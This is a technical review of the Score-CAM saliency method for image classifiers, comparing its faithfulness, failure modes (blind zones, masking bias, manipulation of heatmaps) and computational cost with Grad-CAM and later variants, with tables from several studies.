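Score-CAM had the highest ADCC on four of the six networks, and Grad-CAM had the highest on the other two. The last column of the table gives Grad-CAM's ADCC from a separate study by Cai, which also used all 50,000 validation images.

| Network | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM | Grad-CAM in Cai's study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.52 | 75.65 | 81.66 | |
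| ResNet-18 | 69.98 | 74.24 | 77.30 | 77.10 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.27 | 75.86 | 78.14 | 78.64 |
| ResNet-101 | 76.40 | 76.34 | 78.55 | 78.98 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 76.09 | 73.16 | 75.38 | 76.39 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 77.62 | 74.61 | 75.60 | |

Grad-CAM's result on ResNet-18 is 7 points higher in Cai's study than in the earlier one by Poppi and colleagues, a gap about as large as Score-CAM's entire lead on that network. The two studies differ even more on Grad-CAM's Average Drop on ResNet-50, which was 32.99% in the earlier study and 13.84% in Cai's. Grad-CAM++'s Average Drop hardly changed (12.82% and 14.27%).

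Other results also suggest that the earlier study underestimated Grad-CAM, especially on VGG16. Grad-CAM's Average Drop on that network was 66.42%, not much better than the 72.39% Cai got by drawing the channel weights at random. Its insertion score was 19.6%, while Fake-CAM, whose heatmap doesn't rank the pixels, scored 35.7%. Wang et al. and Zeng et al. both found Grad-CAM slightly ahead of Grad-CAM++ on insertion for VGG16, but Poppi et al. found it 17 points behind.

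The choice of layer may be responsible. Poppi and colleagues used "the last convolutional layer", and Cai used the layer just before global average pooling. These can differ in a ResNet, where the last convolution is followed by a normalisation step, an addition and a ReLU. The convolution's output can contain negative values, which Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ would handle differently. This is a guess, and the studies differ in other ways. Cai explains the class the network predicted and uses the combined score $S_c + \ln P_c$ instead of the logit.

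Score-CAM might also have done better in Cai's set-up, but Cai left it out because of its running time. The change in Grad-CAM++'s scores gives a rough correction. On the four networks that allow a comparison, its ADCC was 1.1 to 1.6 points higher in Cai's study than in the earlier one. If Score-CAM improved by the same amount, it would lead Grad-CAM by about 0.6 to 1.3 points on all four, far less than the 28-point gap on VGG16 in the earlier study.

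### A test on images with known evidence

Comparing measures with one another can't establish which of them is right. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) therefore built images for which they knew where the evidence was. Each image shows a filled or empty circle, square or triangle on a crowded background from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shape's colour, size, angle and position vary at random. Because all six classes use the same backgrounds, the networks must have used the shape to reach their accuracy of about 99% on new images.

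Domeniconi and colleagues ran ten explanation methods, including Score-CAM, on four networks. They used cosine similarity to measure how closely each heatmap matched the pixels of the shape, then checked how well each faithfulness measure tracked that similarity. Average Drop correlated least with it. Average Drop also came last on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds from which researchers can remove a beak or a wing to see how the network's output changes.

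This is the strongest evidence against relying on Average Drop, although the test has limits. Many of the shapes are small, which favours measures that penalise broad heatmaps. The test also treats the whole shape as the evidence, but a network might recognise a triangle by one corner. FunnyBirds is less open to these objections because it measures the effect of each part on the output.

A possible mistake in the formula for Average Drop is more worrying. The printed version divides by the masked image's probability instead of the original image's. If the code does the same, a fall from 0.9 to 0.01 counts as a drop of 8,900% instead of 99%. A few such images could dominate an average and weaken its correlation with anything else.

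ADCC is also easy to fool. Domeniconi and colleagues tried a heatmap that is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. Applying it fades the whole photograph to half its contrast, which often has little effect on a network's output. Complexity is 50% and Coherency is perfect because the heatmap never changes, so with an Average Drop of 10% the ADCC would be 73, similar to the results of real methods.

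Their own proposal, ARCC, replaces Average Drop with a measure called ROAD (Remove And Debias). ROAD ranks the pixels by the heatmap and makes two altered copies of the image, one without the most important pixels and one without the least important. It fills the gaps with a slightly noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, so that the holes themselves are less conspicuous. The score is the difference between the class probabilities of the two copies:

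$$\text{ROAD} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k} \left[P_c(\text{least important } k \text{ removed}) - P_c(\text{most important } k \text{ removed})\right]$$

where $k$ is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels. ROAD depends only on the order of the pixels, so a heatmap can become much more diffuse without changing its score. ARCC adds Complexity and Coherency to catch this. When Domeniconi and colleagues spread out one Grad-CAM++ heatmap by raising its values to the power of 1/8, ROAD stayed at 0.71 and ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. On the synthetic shapes, ARCC tracked the known evidence better than any other measure, and on FunnyBirds it was about level with ROAD.

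They then applied ARCC to 1,000 ordinary ImageNet images, with each method using feature maps from the end of the network's shallowest stage:

| | VGG11 | ResNet18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

LayerCAM, which keeps a separate positive derivative for each cell, beats Score-CAM on three of the four networks. Score-CAM is level with Grad-CAM++ on ResNet18, slightly ahead on VGG11, far ahead on Swin-Tiny and behind on ConvNeXt-Tiny. The standard deviations are large, between 0.22 and 0.36, so a method that is best on one image may be worst on another. With 1,000 images, the averages should have a standard error of about 0.01, so most of the differences in the table should be real, but the order of Score-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on VGG11 is uncertain.

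These results are weak evidence about Score-CAM as most people use it. Shallow feature maps make poor masks for Score-CAM, while LayerCAM's separate derivatives suit shallow layers. The comparison also left out plain Grad-CAM.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

The layer matters so much that a fair comparison has to use the same one for every method. The original pointing game didn't, because it also included three methods that compute gradients for the input pixels: plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, with 41.3%, 42.4% and 44.7% of their energy inside the box. These methods trace the score back through the entire network, whereas Score-CAM's heatmap takes its spatial pattern from the last layer's feature maps, which are already closely tied to objects.

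Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, compared Score-CAM, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM, LayerCAM and several other methods at the same layers of VGG11 and ResNet18. They made 2 × 2 grids of photographs from four different classes, all of which the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. For each class, they measured the share of the heatmap's positive values that fell in that class's quarter of the grid. A perfect heatmap scores 1 and a uniform one scores 0.25.

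At VGG11's last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM localised the classes well, and so did integrated gradients and the product of input and gradient once Rao and colleagues computed them at that layer too. Score-CAM and the other methods that weight feature maps improved from the early layers to the last one, but still localised poorly for around half of the images. This reverses the ranking in the original paper.

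Part of the reason may be that Score-CAM can't give feature maps negative weights. In a grid with a dog, a car, a bird and a clock, a feature map that responds to the car still gets a positive weight in the heatmap for "dog", while Grad-CAM can give it a negative one. This can't be the whole reason, because Ablation-CAM allows negative weights and did poorly too. Rao and colleagues also treat Score-CAM as explaining only the layers after the feature maps, but Algorithm 1 masks the image and reruns the whole network. Their version may therefore not behave exactly like the original.

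The grid test has the same weakness as the pointing game. The network processes all four photographs together, and a second dog of another breed may raise the score of the first. Rao and colleagues removed this uncertainty with a stricter test, DiFull, which passes each quarter through the convolutional layers separately and gives it its own classifier. Only one quarter can then affect the score, so anything highlighted elsewhere is wrong.

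One test used images with photographs of the same class in two opposite corners. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM highlighted both photographs, even though only one could have affected the score. These methods give each feature map a single weight, so a map that responds to both objects highlights both. LayerCAM highlighted only the correct one. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that every CAM method they tested except HiResCAM had a related fault, highlighting regions that the network can't use.

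### The randomised-weights check

A heatmap can outline an object neatly without depending on what the network has learned, as an edge detector would for many photographs. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this problem by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output backwards, and recomputing the heatmap. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the network learned. A second test trains the network on randomly shuffled labels.

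Wang and colleagues ran the first version on Score-CAM, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, randomising VGG16 from the top layer down. They judged by eye that all three methods pass, using a figure that shows the heatmaps changing as more layers become random. The check therefore gives no reason to prefer Score-CAM, and because they didn't measure similarity, we can't tell how much each method's heatmaps changed. Adebayo and colleagues had measured similarity in several ways, including the rank correlation of the pixels and SSIM, an index that compares the structure of two images patch by patch.

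Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues measured rank correlations for newer methods on 60 brain scans, but not for Score-CAM. They first randomised only the final classifier, which leaves the feature maps intact. A correlation of 1 means the pixels keep the same order.

| Method | Correlation with the original heatmap |
|---|---|
| LayerCAM | 0.920 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 |
| HiResCAM | 0.265 |

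The heatmaps of LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, the two methods that discard negative derivatives, changed least. This makes LayerCAM's good results under ARCC less convincing, since its heatmap stayed nearly the same when the network could no longer classify anything. Randomising only the classifier might also change Score-CAM's heatmap less than Grad-CAM's, because with a channel softmax Score-CAM's heatmap is always a positively weighted average of the same feature maps. The difference would be smaller if a few random scores happened to dominate the softmax.

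Even with such a measurement, the check would work better as a pass-or-fail test than as a ranking. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022) proves that the expected SSIM between two heatmaps is closest to zero when they are statistically unrelated. A method that adds random noise therefore looks more sensitive to the network's weights than it is. Such a ranking would put Score-CAM's smooth heatmaps at a disadvantage, whether or not they were more faithful.

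## When does a Score-CAM map mislead?

An average faithfulness score is little help in judging a single heatmap. Most of Score-CAM's known failures come from a particular step in its computation, so a user can often predict which images and networks they will affect.

### Highlighting regions the network ignores

Score-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, so it can't dim one part of a map without dimming the rest. If a map responds to two dogs in an image but the classifier uses only the upper one, Score-CAM still highlights the lower one.

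Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested this failure on a network whose output provably does not depend on part of the image. They removed the final pooling step from a VGG16-like network and held the weights from the bottom nine rows of its 14 × 14 feature maps to the first dense layer at zero throughout training. The classifier could therefore use only the top five rows. Cells in those rows still depend on pixels further down, because convolutions mix neighbouring positions. Tracing these connections back to the image showed that the bottom 54 of its 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, could not affect the output.

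The network still classified images reasonably well, with a top-5 accuracy on ImageNet of 87.0%, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the block. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think the loss was small because ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the centre.

They then made two sets of 100 images, each showing two animals of the same class, with one in the blind zone. For the first set, STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. For the second, STACK-GEN, they used the image generator DALL·E 3 to draw one animal stacked on top of another, which avoids a visible seam. They measured the norm of the heatmap (the square root of the sum of its squared values) inside the blind zone, as a percentage of the norm of the whole heatmap. These are the results for six of the eight methods:

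| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |

The percentages make the problem look larger than it is because the norm uses squares. A heatmap that scores 20% has only 4% of its total squared brightness in the blind zone, and a uniform heatmap would score 49%. But the correct value is zero, and even a faint highlight on the lower animal can suggest that the network used it.

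Score-CAM did best among the methods that give each map a single weight, but its lead over Grad-CAM is only about 3 points. The standard deviation between images was 10 points or more, so the lead could partly be chance. The lead also has a plausible explanation. If a feature map is active only in the blind zone, its masked image scores about the same as a plain grey image, so Score-CAM gives the map a low weight. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives over all cells, including upper cells where the map is inactive, so it can still give the map a high weight.

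HiResCAM scores zero because it multiplies each cell by its own derivative, which is zero in the blocked rows. Those zeros also leave the bottom 61% of its heatmap blank, although the network ignores only the bottom 24%. Pixels between these two boundaries can affect the output through the cells above them, so HiResCAM may hide evidence that the network used.

This failure can't occur at the last layer of a ResNet, because global average pooling weights every location equally. An ordinary VGG16 has no blocked rows, but its dense layers probably cause a milder version of the problem.

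### What masking does to the score

Score-CAM's weights depend on the network's output for photographs mostly faded to grey, which may be unlike anything in the training data. Researchers call the resulting distortion missingness bias. Eshghi and colleagues list sensitivity to mask design as a recurring weakness of gradient-free methods.

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) fine-tuned a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, to detect tumours in brain scans. It detected a tumour in one full scan, but predicted "healthy" when black squares covered irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. Masking systematically shifted predictions towards "healthy". If the same thing happened in Score-CAM, the feature map that marks the tumour could get a low weight.

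Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured the effect on a ResNet-50. They covered more and more of each ImageNet photograph with 16 × 16-pixel squares and averaged the accuracy over the whole process:

| How they hid the squares | Random squares first | Most important squares first |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 |
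| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 |

When parts of the image were covered with black or grey squares, hiding random parts damaged the network's predictions more than hiding the most important parts first. If masking only removed information, the opposite should happen. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to scattered squares looking like a maze or a crossword, both ImageNet classes. Their method, layer masking, runs the network only on the visible part of the image. At each layer, it fills the cells just outside the visible region with averages of their visible neighbours, then passes the mask to the next layer. With this method, hiding the most important parts first did more damage, as expected.

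The outline of a mask can also affect the score. Balasubramanian and Feizi masked whole objects exactly, which left holes in the shape of sunglasses or obelisks. They then cut each mask into four pieces and swapped the pieces around, which destroyed the outline and exposed parts of the object. Accuracy should be much lower with the exact mask than with the rearranged one, because the exact mask hides the whole object. For sunglasses and obelisks, this drop was much smaller with black or grey filling than with layer masking, so the shape of the hole probably helped the network identify the class. The fill colour also mattered, as the network often mistook the prairie grouse for the black grouse when the filling was black.

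*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (the 2022 paper that introduced the ROAD measure) warns that this leak can also distort tests of heatmaps. A classifier retrained on masked images can reach high accuracy from the positions of the hidden pixels alone.

None of these experiments tested Score-CAM, and there are two reasons to expect smaller effects there. Balasubramanian and Feizi suspect that sharp mask edges trigger the network's edge-detecting filters, and Score-CAM's masks have soft edges. The channel softmax also cancels any bias that changes the target logit of every masked image by the same amount.

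However, the bias probably varies between masks. Sridhar and colleagues found that it depends strongly on how much of the input is hidden. A feature map with one small active spot hides far more of the image than a map that is active across half of it, so Score-CAM may weight narrow and broad maps differently for reasons unrelated to the evidence in them. In the brain-scan example, narrow maps would get too little weight for "tumour" and too much for "healthy".

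Training on images with random parts covered in grey can reduce the problem. A ResNet-50 trained this way lost much less accuracy when Balasubramanian and Feizi greyed out parts of its input, but it still relied on the outline of the mask for some classes.

Another option is to correct the network's output. Sridhar and colleagues replace the logits $z$ with $Wz + b$, fitting matrix $W$ and vector $b$ so that a masked input gives the same prediction as the original. This improved the explanations from LIME and SHAP, two other methods that score masked inputs, and separate corrections for different amounts of masking reduced the bias further. In Score-CAM, the channel softmax would cancel a single $b$, but not separate values of $b$ for narrow and broad masks. With 1,000 ImageNet classes, $W$ would have a million entries and could easily overfit, so Sridhar and colleagues suggest using only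 its diagonal when there are many classes.

Layer masking also improved LIME. For 16 × 16 squares, the cosine similarity between LIME's scores and the object's true position was 0.250 with layer masking and 0.078 with grey filling. Layer masking requires every pixel to be either visible or hidden, so Score-CAM can't use it directly with its soft masks. Thresholding the masks would make them suitable but discard the differences in brightness within each one.

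Score-CAM underrates features that matter only in combination, because it scores each region with the rest of the image hidden. Even a perfect way of hiding pixels would not fix this. *Poly-CAM* (2022) addresses the problem by also measuring how far the score falls when the region is hidden and everything else stays visible.

This partly helps with the network whose logit is $\text{ReLU}(R + G - 2)$, for which Score-CAM weights the irrelevant blue map as highly as the red and green maps. Hiding the region of the red or green map lowers the logit from 1 to 0, while hiding the region of the blue map lowers it only to 0.5. The blue map now has the lowest value, but that value isn't zero because the map's region also contains the half-red pixel.

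### Weak maps, strong maps and tampering

Because Score-CAM rescales each feature map before using it as a mask, a weakly activated channel reveals its region of the image as fully as a strongly activated one. If that region contains a dog's head, the weak channel gets a high weight because of features that other channels detected. If the feature maps are taken before the ReLU, this can happen even to a channel whose values range from −5 to −4.9, all of which the ReLU would set to zero.

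The final sum limits the damage because it uses the original values. Let $S_i$ be the logit of the image masked by map $i$. With the channel softmax, the peak of map $i$ adds more to the heatmap than the peak of map $j$ only if

$$S_i - S_j > \ln\left(\frac{\max A^j}{\max A^i}\right)$$

For peaks of 0.1 and 40, the right-hand side is $\ln 400$, or about 6. The weak map can dominate only if its masked image scores at least 6 logits higher, a large but possible gap. This limit doesn't apply to implementations that sum the rescaled masks, such as Itakura's MATLAB script.

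The same inequality shows how a strong but irrelevant map can mislead. If an irrelevant map peaks at 40 and a relevant one at 4, the irrelevant map is brighter unless its masked image scores at least 2.3 logits lower. Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026), in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, likewise warn that Score-CAM may emphasise regions with high activations that are irrelevant to the class, although they don't present a test of this claim. (*ScoreCAM++*, a later variant, changes the rescaling step and suppresses low values.)

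Score-CAM is also easy to manipulate because it depends on raw activations. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) fine-tuned networks so that Grad-CAM's heatmaps changed radically while accuracy stayed about the same. Manipulating Score-CAM on VGG16 doesn't even require training. Someone could multiply the activations of one channel in the last convolutional layer by 1,000 and scale down the next layer's weights to match, which would change the heatmap but not the predictions.

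That channel's map would then dominate the heatmap unless its channel weight is tiny. A developer whose classifier relies on a watermark could pick a channel that responds to the animal, and the heatmap would make the classifier appear to rely on the animal. The same change wouldn't affect Grad-CAM's heatmap.

### Evidence against a class

A region can also matter because it lowers the score for a class, as a zebra's stripes do for "horse". Score-CAM can't show this when the channel softmax makes every weight positive. In a heatmap for "horse", the striped flank may look no different from a patch of grass that had no effect on the score, so the heatmap won't show why the score was low.

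Using the CIC itself as the weight allows negative values. *FD-CAM* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) also allows them, by subtracting a constant from its weights. Negative weights let one map cancel another, but the final ReLU still turns negative cells to zero. The striped flank would be blank, and a blank area could mean either no evidence or evidence against the class.

### Features that similar classes share

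Heatmaps for two similar classes can be nearly identical, because the same features raise both scores. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the blue grosbeak and the grandala, two birds with blue bodies. Grad-CAM highlights the body for both, but wing colour distinguishes them.

Finer-CAM therefore explains the difference between two scores. For Score-CAM, with $c$ as the target class and $d$ as a similar class, the channel weight becomes

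$$\alpha_k = S_c(X \circ H^k) - \gamma\, S_d(X \circ H^k) - S_c(X_b)$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. If $\gamma$ is 0, the weight is the ordinary CIC. Zhang and colleagues use 0.6 by default and average the results for the three most similar classes. They don't apply a channel softmax, so a feature that supports the similar class more strongly can get a negative weight.

The earlier example of a tiger cat and a tabby shows what $\gamma$ does. The cat's face has a logit of 8 for "tiger cat" and 10 for "tabby", and its tail has logits of 4 and 2. Suppose the baseline logits are zero.

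| $\gamma$ | Weight of the face | Weight of the tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 1 | −2 | 2 |

With $\gamma = 0$, the heatmap mainly shows where the evidence for "tiger cat" is, while with $\gamma = 1$ it shows what favours "tiger cat" over "tabby". Using class probabilities as weights also takes competing classes into account, but the user can't choose which class to compare against or how strong the comparison is.

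(The formula has a small inconsistency, because it subtracts the baseline score for class $c$ but not for class $d$. A masked image with the same logits as the baseline should get a weight of zero, but it gets $-\gamma S_d(X_b)$. Subtracting $S_c(X_b) - \gamma S_d(X_b)$ would fix this.)

The choice of comparison class can greatly change the heatmap. For a photograph of an Andean siskin, plain Grad-CAM highlighted the yellow neck and chest, which several similar birds also have. Finer-CAM highlighted the wing when comparing the siskin with the Patagonian sierra finch, the head when comparing it with the canary, and the back when comparing it with the bananaquit. Subtracting one finished heatmap from another doesn't give the same result, because each has already been through a ReLU, and Zhang and colleagues found such differences noisy.

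The improvement was measured by relative drop, which is the fall in the target class's probability minus the fall in the most similar class's probability when the 5% of pixels with the highest values in each heatmap are hidden. A high relative drop means that the hidden pixels distinguished the two classes. The classifiers were linear layers trained on top of the image encoder from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The table also shows the share of each heatmap's energy inside the box around the object, where boxes were available.

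| | Relative drop: Birds-525 | Relative drop: CUB-200 (birds) | Relative drop: Cars | Energy in box: CUB-200 | Energy in box: Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 0.151 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.670 | 0.565 |
| Score-CAM with Finer-CAM | 0.163 | 0.098 | 0.054 | 0.683 | 0.575 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.174 | 0.101 | 0.055 | 0.582 | 0.561 |
| Grad-CAM with Finer-CAM | 0.192 | 0.112 | 0.060 | 0.629 | 0.565 |

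A heatmap can locate an object well and still be a poor guide to why the network chose one species over another. On CUB-200, Score-CAM puts much more of its energy on the bird than Grad-CAM does, yet hiding the brightest pixels in its map does less to separate the bird from similar species. Finer-CAM raises Score-CAM's relative drop by 6% to 9%, but the result is still slightly below plain Grad-CAM's on all three datasets.

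The relative drop measures nearly the same difference that Finer-CAM uses to set its weights, so it favours Finer-CAM just as Average Drop favours Score-CAM. On the ordinary deletion test, adding Finer-CAM barely changed Score-CAM's score (0.088 without it and 0.089 with it on Birds-525). Zhang and colleagues argue that deletion is a poor test here because it ignores similar classes and covers the whole image, while the distinguishing details are small.

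### Objects smaller than a cell

A heatmap cannot show finer detail than the grid of its feature maps, which is 14 × 14 for VGG16's last convolutional layer and 7 × 7 for a standard ResNet. If two small objects fall within the same cell, no choice of weights can separate them.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues estimate from the geometry that adding finer layers starts to help when the target covers fewer than about four grid cells. Four cells make up about 8% of the image on a 7 × 7 grid and 2% on a 14 × 14 grid. Many medical targets are near or below these limits. The tumours in their brain scans, for example, cover only a few per cent of the image.

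The pointing game tests whether the brightest point of a heatmap is on the target. In this test, combining several layers raised the accuracy of one gradient-based method by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects but only 1 point for the largest.

The coarse grid affects both the heatmap and the weights, because Score-CAM also uses the feature maps as masks. A single active cell on a 7 × 7 grid becomes a soft patch 64 pixels wide, which fades to half strength 16 pixels from its centre. Such a mask can't show a ring 15 pixels across without also showing much of the finger. The weight then reflects both, and the heatmap looks the same whether the classifier recognised the ring or the hand.

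An earlier layer has a finer grid, but its feature maps make poor masks. *Poly-CAM* combines maps from several layers to get a sharper heatmap. A user can also crop the photograph around the object and enlarge the crop, so that the object covers more cells. But cropping removes context, and the network may classify the new image for different reasons.

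## What does Score-CAM cost, and how have later methods changed it?

Score-CAM runs the network once to produce the feature maps, then once more for every channel of the chosen layer. The last convolutional layer has 512 channels in VGG16 and 2,048 in ResNet-50, so one heatmap takes 513 or 2,049 forward passes. With the channel softmax, the baseline image's score cancels, so that image needs no pass. Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and one backward pass, which only has to go from the class score back to the feature maps.

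The total computation depends on the work per pass as well as the number of passes. VGG16 needs about 15.5 billion multiplications per image and ResNet-50 about 4 billion. One Score-CAM heatmap therefore takes roughly 8 trillion multiplications on either network, even though ResNet-50 has four times as many channels.

Score-CAM's masked images are the same for every class, and each forward pass produces logits for all 1,000 classes. Software that stores these logits can therefore compute a heatmap for any class without running the network again, whereas Grad-CAM needs a new backward pass for each class.

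### What batching saves

Sending 32 masked images through the network together saves time, even though the number of multiplications stays the same, because a graphics processor (GPU) has thousands of arithmetic units and a single small image leaves many of them idle. Batching also spreads the fixed time needed to start each layer's computation over 32 images. Once the GPU is fully busy, larger batches don't save any more time per image.

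Memory also limits the batch size. The output of VGG16's first layer has 64 × 224 × 224 values, or about 13 megabytes per image at four bytes each. A batch of 32 therefore needs 411 megabytes for this output, and running all 512 masked images at once needs 6.6 gigabytes. Software can discard each layer's output as soon as the next layer has used it, because Score-CAM has no backward pass that would need it.

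Byun and Lee (2022) report in *Recipro-CAM* that Grad-CAM took 16 milliseconds for one image on a ResNet-50. Score-CAM took 2,040 milliseconds because it had to process about 2,048 masked images, at about 1 millisecond each.

### Measured times

Three sets of timings compare Score-CAM with Grad-CAM and specify the hardware used. In *Group-CAM*, Zhang, Rao and Yang (2021) averaged their timings over 5,000 images. Byun and Lee averaged theirs over 1,000, and Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues over 30.

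| Timings from | Network | GPU | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Rao and Yang | ResNet-50 | RTX 2080 Ti | 0.03 s | 2.46 s | 82 |
| Byun and Lee | ResNet-50 | RTX 3090 | 0.016 s | 2.04 s | 127 |
| Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues | EfficientNet-B1 | T4 | 0.916 s | 7.50 s | 8.2 |

The last ratio is out of line with the others, more likely because Grad-CAM was slow than because Score-CAM was fast. EfficientNet-B1 needs only about 0.7 billion multiplications per image, a sixth as many as ResNet-50, yet Grad-CAM took 57 times as long on it as on Byun and Lee's ResNet-50. A T4 is slower than an RTX 3090, but by much less than a factor of 57. Most of Grad-CAM's 916 milliseconds is probably fixed overhead that every method incurs once per image. If 900 milliseconds of each method's time were overhead, the remaining work would take 16 milliseconds for Grad-CAM and 6,596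 for Score-CAM, a ratio of about 400.

The ratio also depends on the number of channels and how well batching fills the GPU. Byun and Lee add input image size and network size as factors. The figures "eight times slower" and "127 times slower" are therefore correct for particular set-ups but don't apply to other networks or machines.

A few seconds rarely matter for a single image, but they add up in large tests. At the speeds Byun and Lee reported, Score-CAM would take 28 hours to process the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, while Grad-CAM would take 13 minutes. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues left Score-CAM out of their main comparison because it takes so much computation, as did Cai, so some recent evaluations provide little information about it. Score-CAM is still fast for a perturbation method. In Zhang, Rao and Yang's test, RISE, another perturbation method, took 38 seconds per image.

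### Fewer masks

The simplest way to save passes is to skip some channels. The Keras library tf-keras-vis can restrict Score-CAM to the channels whose values have the highest standard deviation across the feature map. With ten channels, VGG16 needs 10 masked passes instead of 512. The skipped channels usually have low or nearly uniform values across the map, so they would have added little visible structure to the heatmap.

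But a channel's variability doesn't depend on the class. In a photograph of a large dog and a small cat, most of the ten channels may respond to the dog, leaving few that help build a "tiger cat" heatmap. gScoreCAM, a variant for CLIP, chooses the channels with the largest gradients. This ties the selection to the class but makes the method depend on gradients again, so a saturated channel may never get a mask.

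Group-CAM keeps all the channels but merges them before masking. It splits them into 32 groups of neighbours, which makes 64 channels per group for ResNet-50. Within each group $g$, it adds up the feature maps using Grad-CAM's weights, here written $w_k$:

$$M_g = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_{k \in g} w_k A^k\right)$$

It then sets the lowest 70% of the cells to zero, rescales the rest to run from 0 to 1 and enlarges the result into a mask $H_g$. Where the mask hides the image, Group-CAM fills in a heavily blurred copy $\tilde{X}$ instead of grey. The weight of each mask is the gain in score over the blurred copy alone:

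$$\alpha_g = S_c\left(X \circ H_g + \tilde{X} \circ (1 - H_g)\right) - S_c(\tilde{X})$$

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the masks, followed by a ReLU. The whole computation needs 34 forward passes and one backward pass. In Zhang, Rao and Yang's test, it took 0.09 seconds, 27 times faster than Score-CAM.

The drawback is that Group-CAM uses gradients. In the two-colour example, with one colour per group, red's gradient is zero, so the red mask is empty and the heatmap shows only green, as Grad-CAM's does. The groups are also arbitrary, because the order of a layer's channels has no meaning. Shuffling the channels doesn't change the network's predictions, but it can change the heatmap. However, unlike Score-CAM, Group-CAM doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale of each channel, because that scale cancels in the product $w_k A^k$.

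A small number of groups is enough. On 5,000 ImageNet images, the insertion score minus the deletion score rose from 50.5 percentage points with one group to 53.1 with four and 54.2 with 32. Using 256 groups added only another 0.4 points.

Group-CAM and Score-CAM are about equal in quality. On VGG19 and all 50,000 validation images, Zhang, Rao and Yang found a better insertion score for Group-CAM (56.8% against 55.1%) and a worse deletion score (12.3% against 11.5%). Their insertion test favours Group-CAM because it starts from a blurred image much like the one Group-CAM uses to set its weights. Li and colleagues found the reverse on 2,000 images with VGG16, where Group-CAM was slightly worse on insertion (0.540 against 0.542) and better on deletion (0.092 against 0.106). Group-CAM scored clearly higher in the pointing game on COCO (57.5% against 51.0%), but Grad-CAM reached 56.7%, so most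 of that lead probably comes from the gradients.

Cluster-CAM groups channels by similarity instead of by position. It sorts the feature maps into clusters with an unsupervised algorithm, scores each cluster instead of each map, and merges the clusters into one heatmap. This reduces Score-CAM's redundant passes, since two channels that respond in the same place produce nearly the same mask and score. However, the method loses the differences between maps within a cluster, and the user has to choose the number of clusters. With too few, a channel that responds to a dog's collar may end up in a cluster that covers the whole dog.

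### Masking inside the network

Score-CAM has to rerun all the layers because it masks the image. A method that changes the feature maps can start from the stored maps and run only the layers after them. For VGG16, those are mainly the three dense layers, which need about 124 million multiplications, less than 1% of a full pass. Even Ablation-CAM, which removes the 512 maps one at a time, then costs only about as much as four full passes. (Software that reruns the whole network for every removed map loses this advantage.)

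ReciproCAM, Byun and Lee's method, uses this shortcut and masks positions instead of channels. For each cell $n$ of the grid, it keeps the values of all channels at that cell and sets every other cell to zero. It runs the remaining layers and records the class probability:

$$y_n = P_c\left(A \circ M^n\right)$$

$A$ stands for all the feature maps together, and $M^n$ is 1 at cell $n$ and 0 elsewhere. The heatmap is the grid of these probabilities, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with no weighted sum of feature maps. ResNet-50's 7 × 7 grid needs 49 short runs of about 2 million multiplications each, which together take about 2.5% of the computation of one ordinary pass. In Byun and Lee's test, ReciproCAM took 13.8 milliseconds per image, slightly less than Grad-CAM and 1/148 of Score-CAM's time. Because ReciproCAM needs no gradients, it also works on networks converted to formats such as ONNX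 or OpenVINO for deployment.

What ReciproCAM gives up is the test on the image itself. The values in a cell already reflect a wide area of the photograph, and the method never checks what happens when that area disappears. In a ResNet, it comes very close to the original CAM. Global average pooling turns a single remaining cell into

$$S_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k A^k_n + \text{bias}$$

which is the original CAM's value at that cell, divided by the number of cells, plus a constant. The only new elements are the class softmax, which brings in the competing classes, and the final rescaling. In VGG16, the dense layers make the result differ more from CAM, but they also bring back Score-CAM's blind spot: two cells that support the class only in combination may both score near zero.

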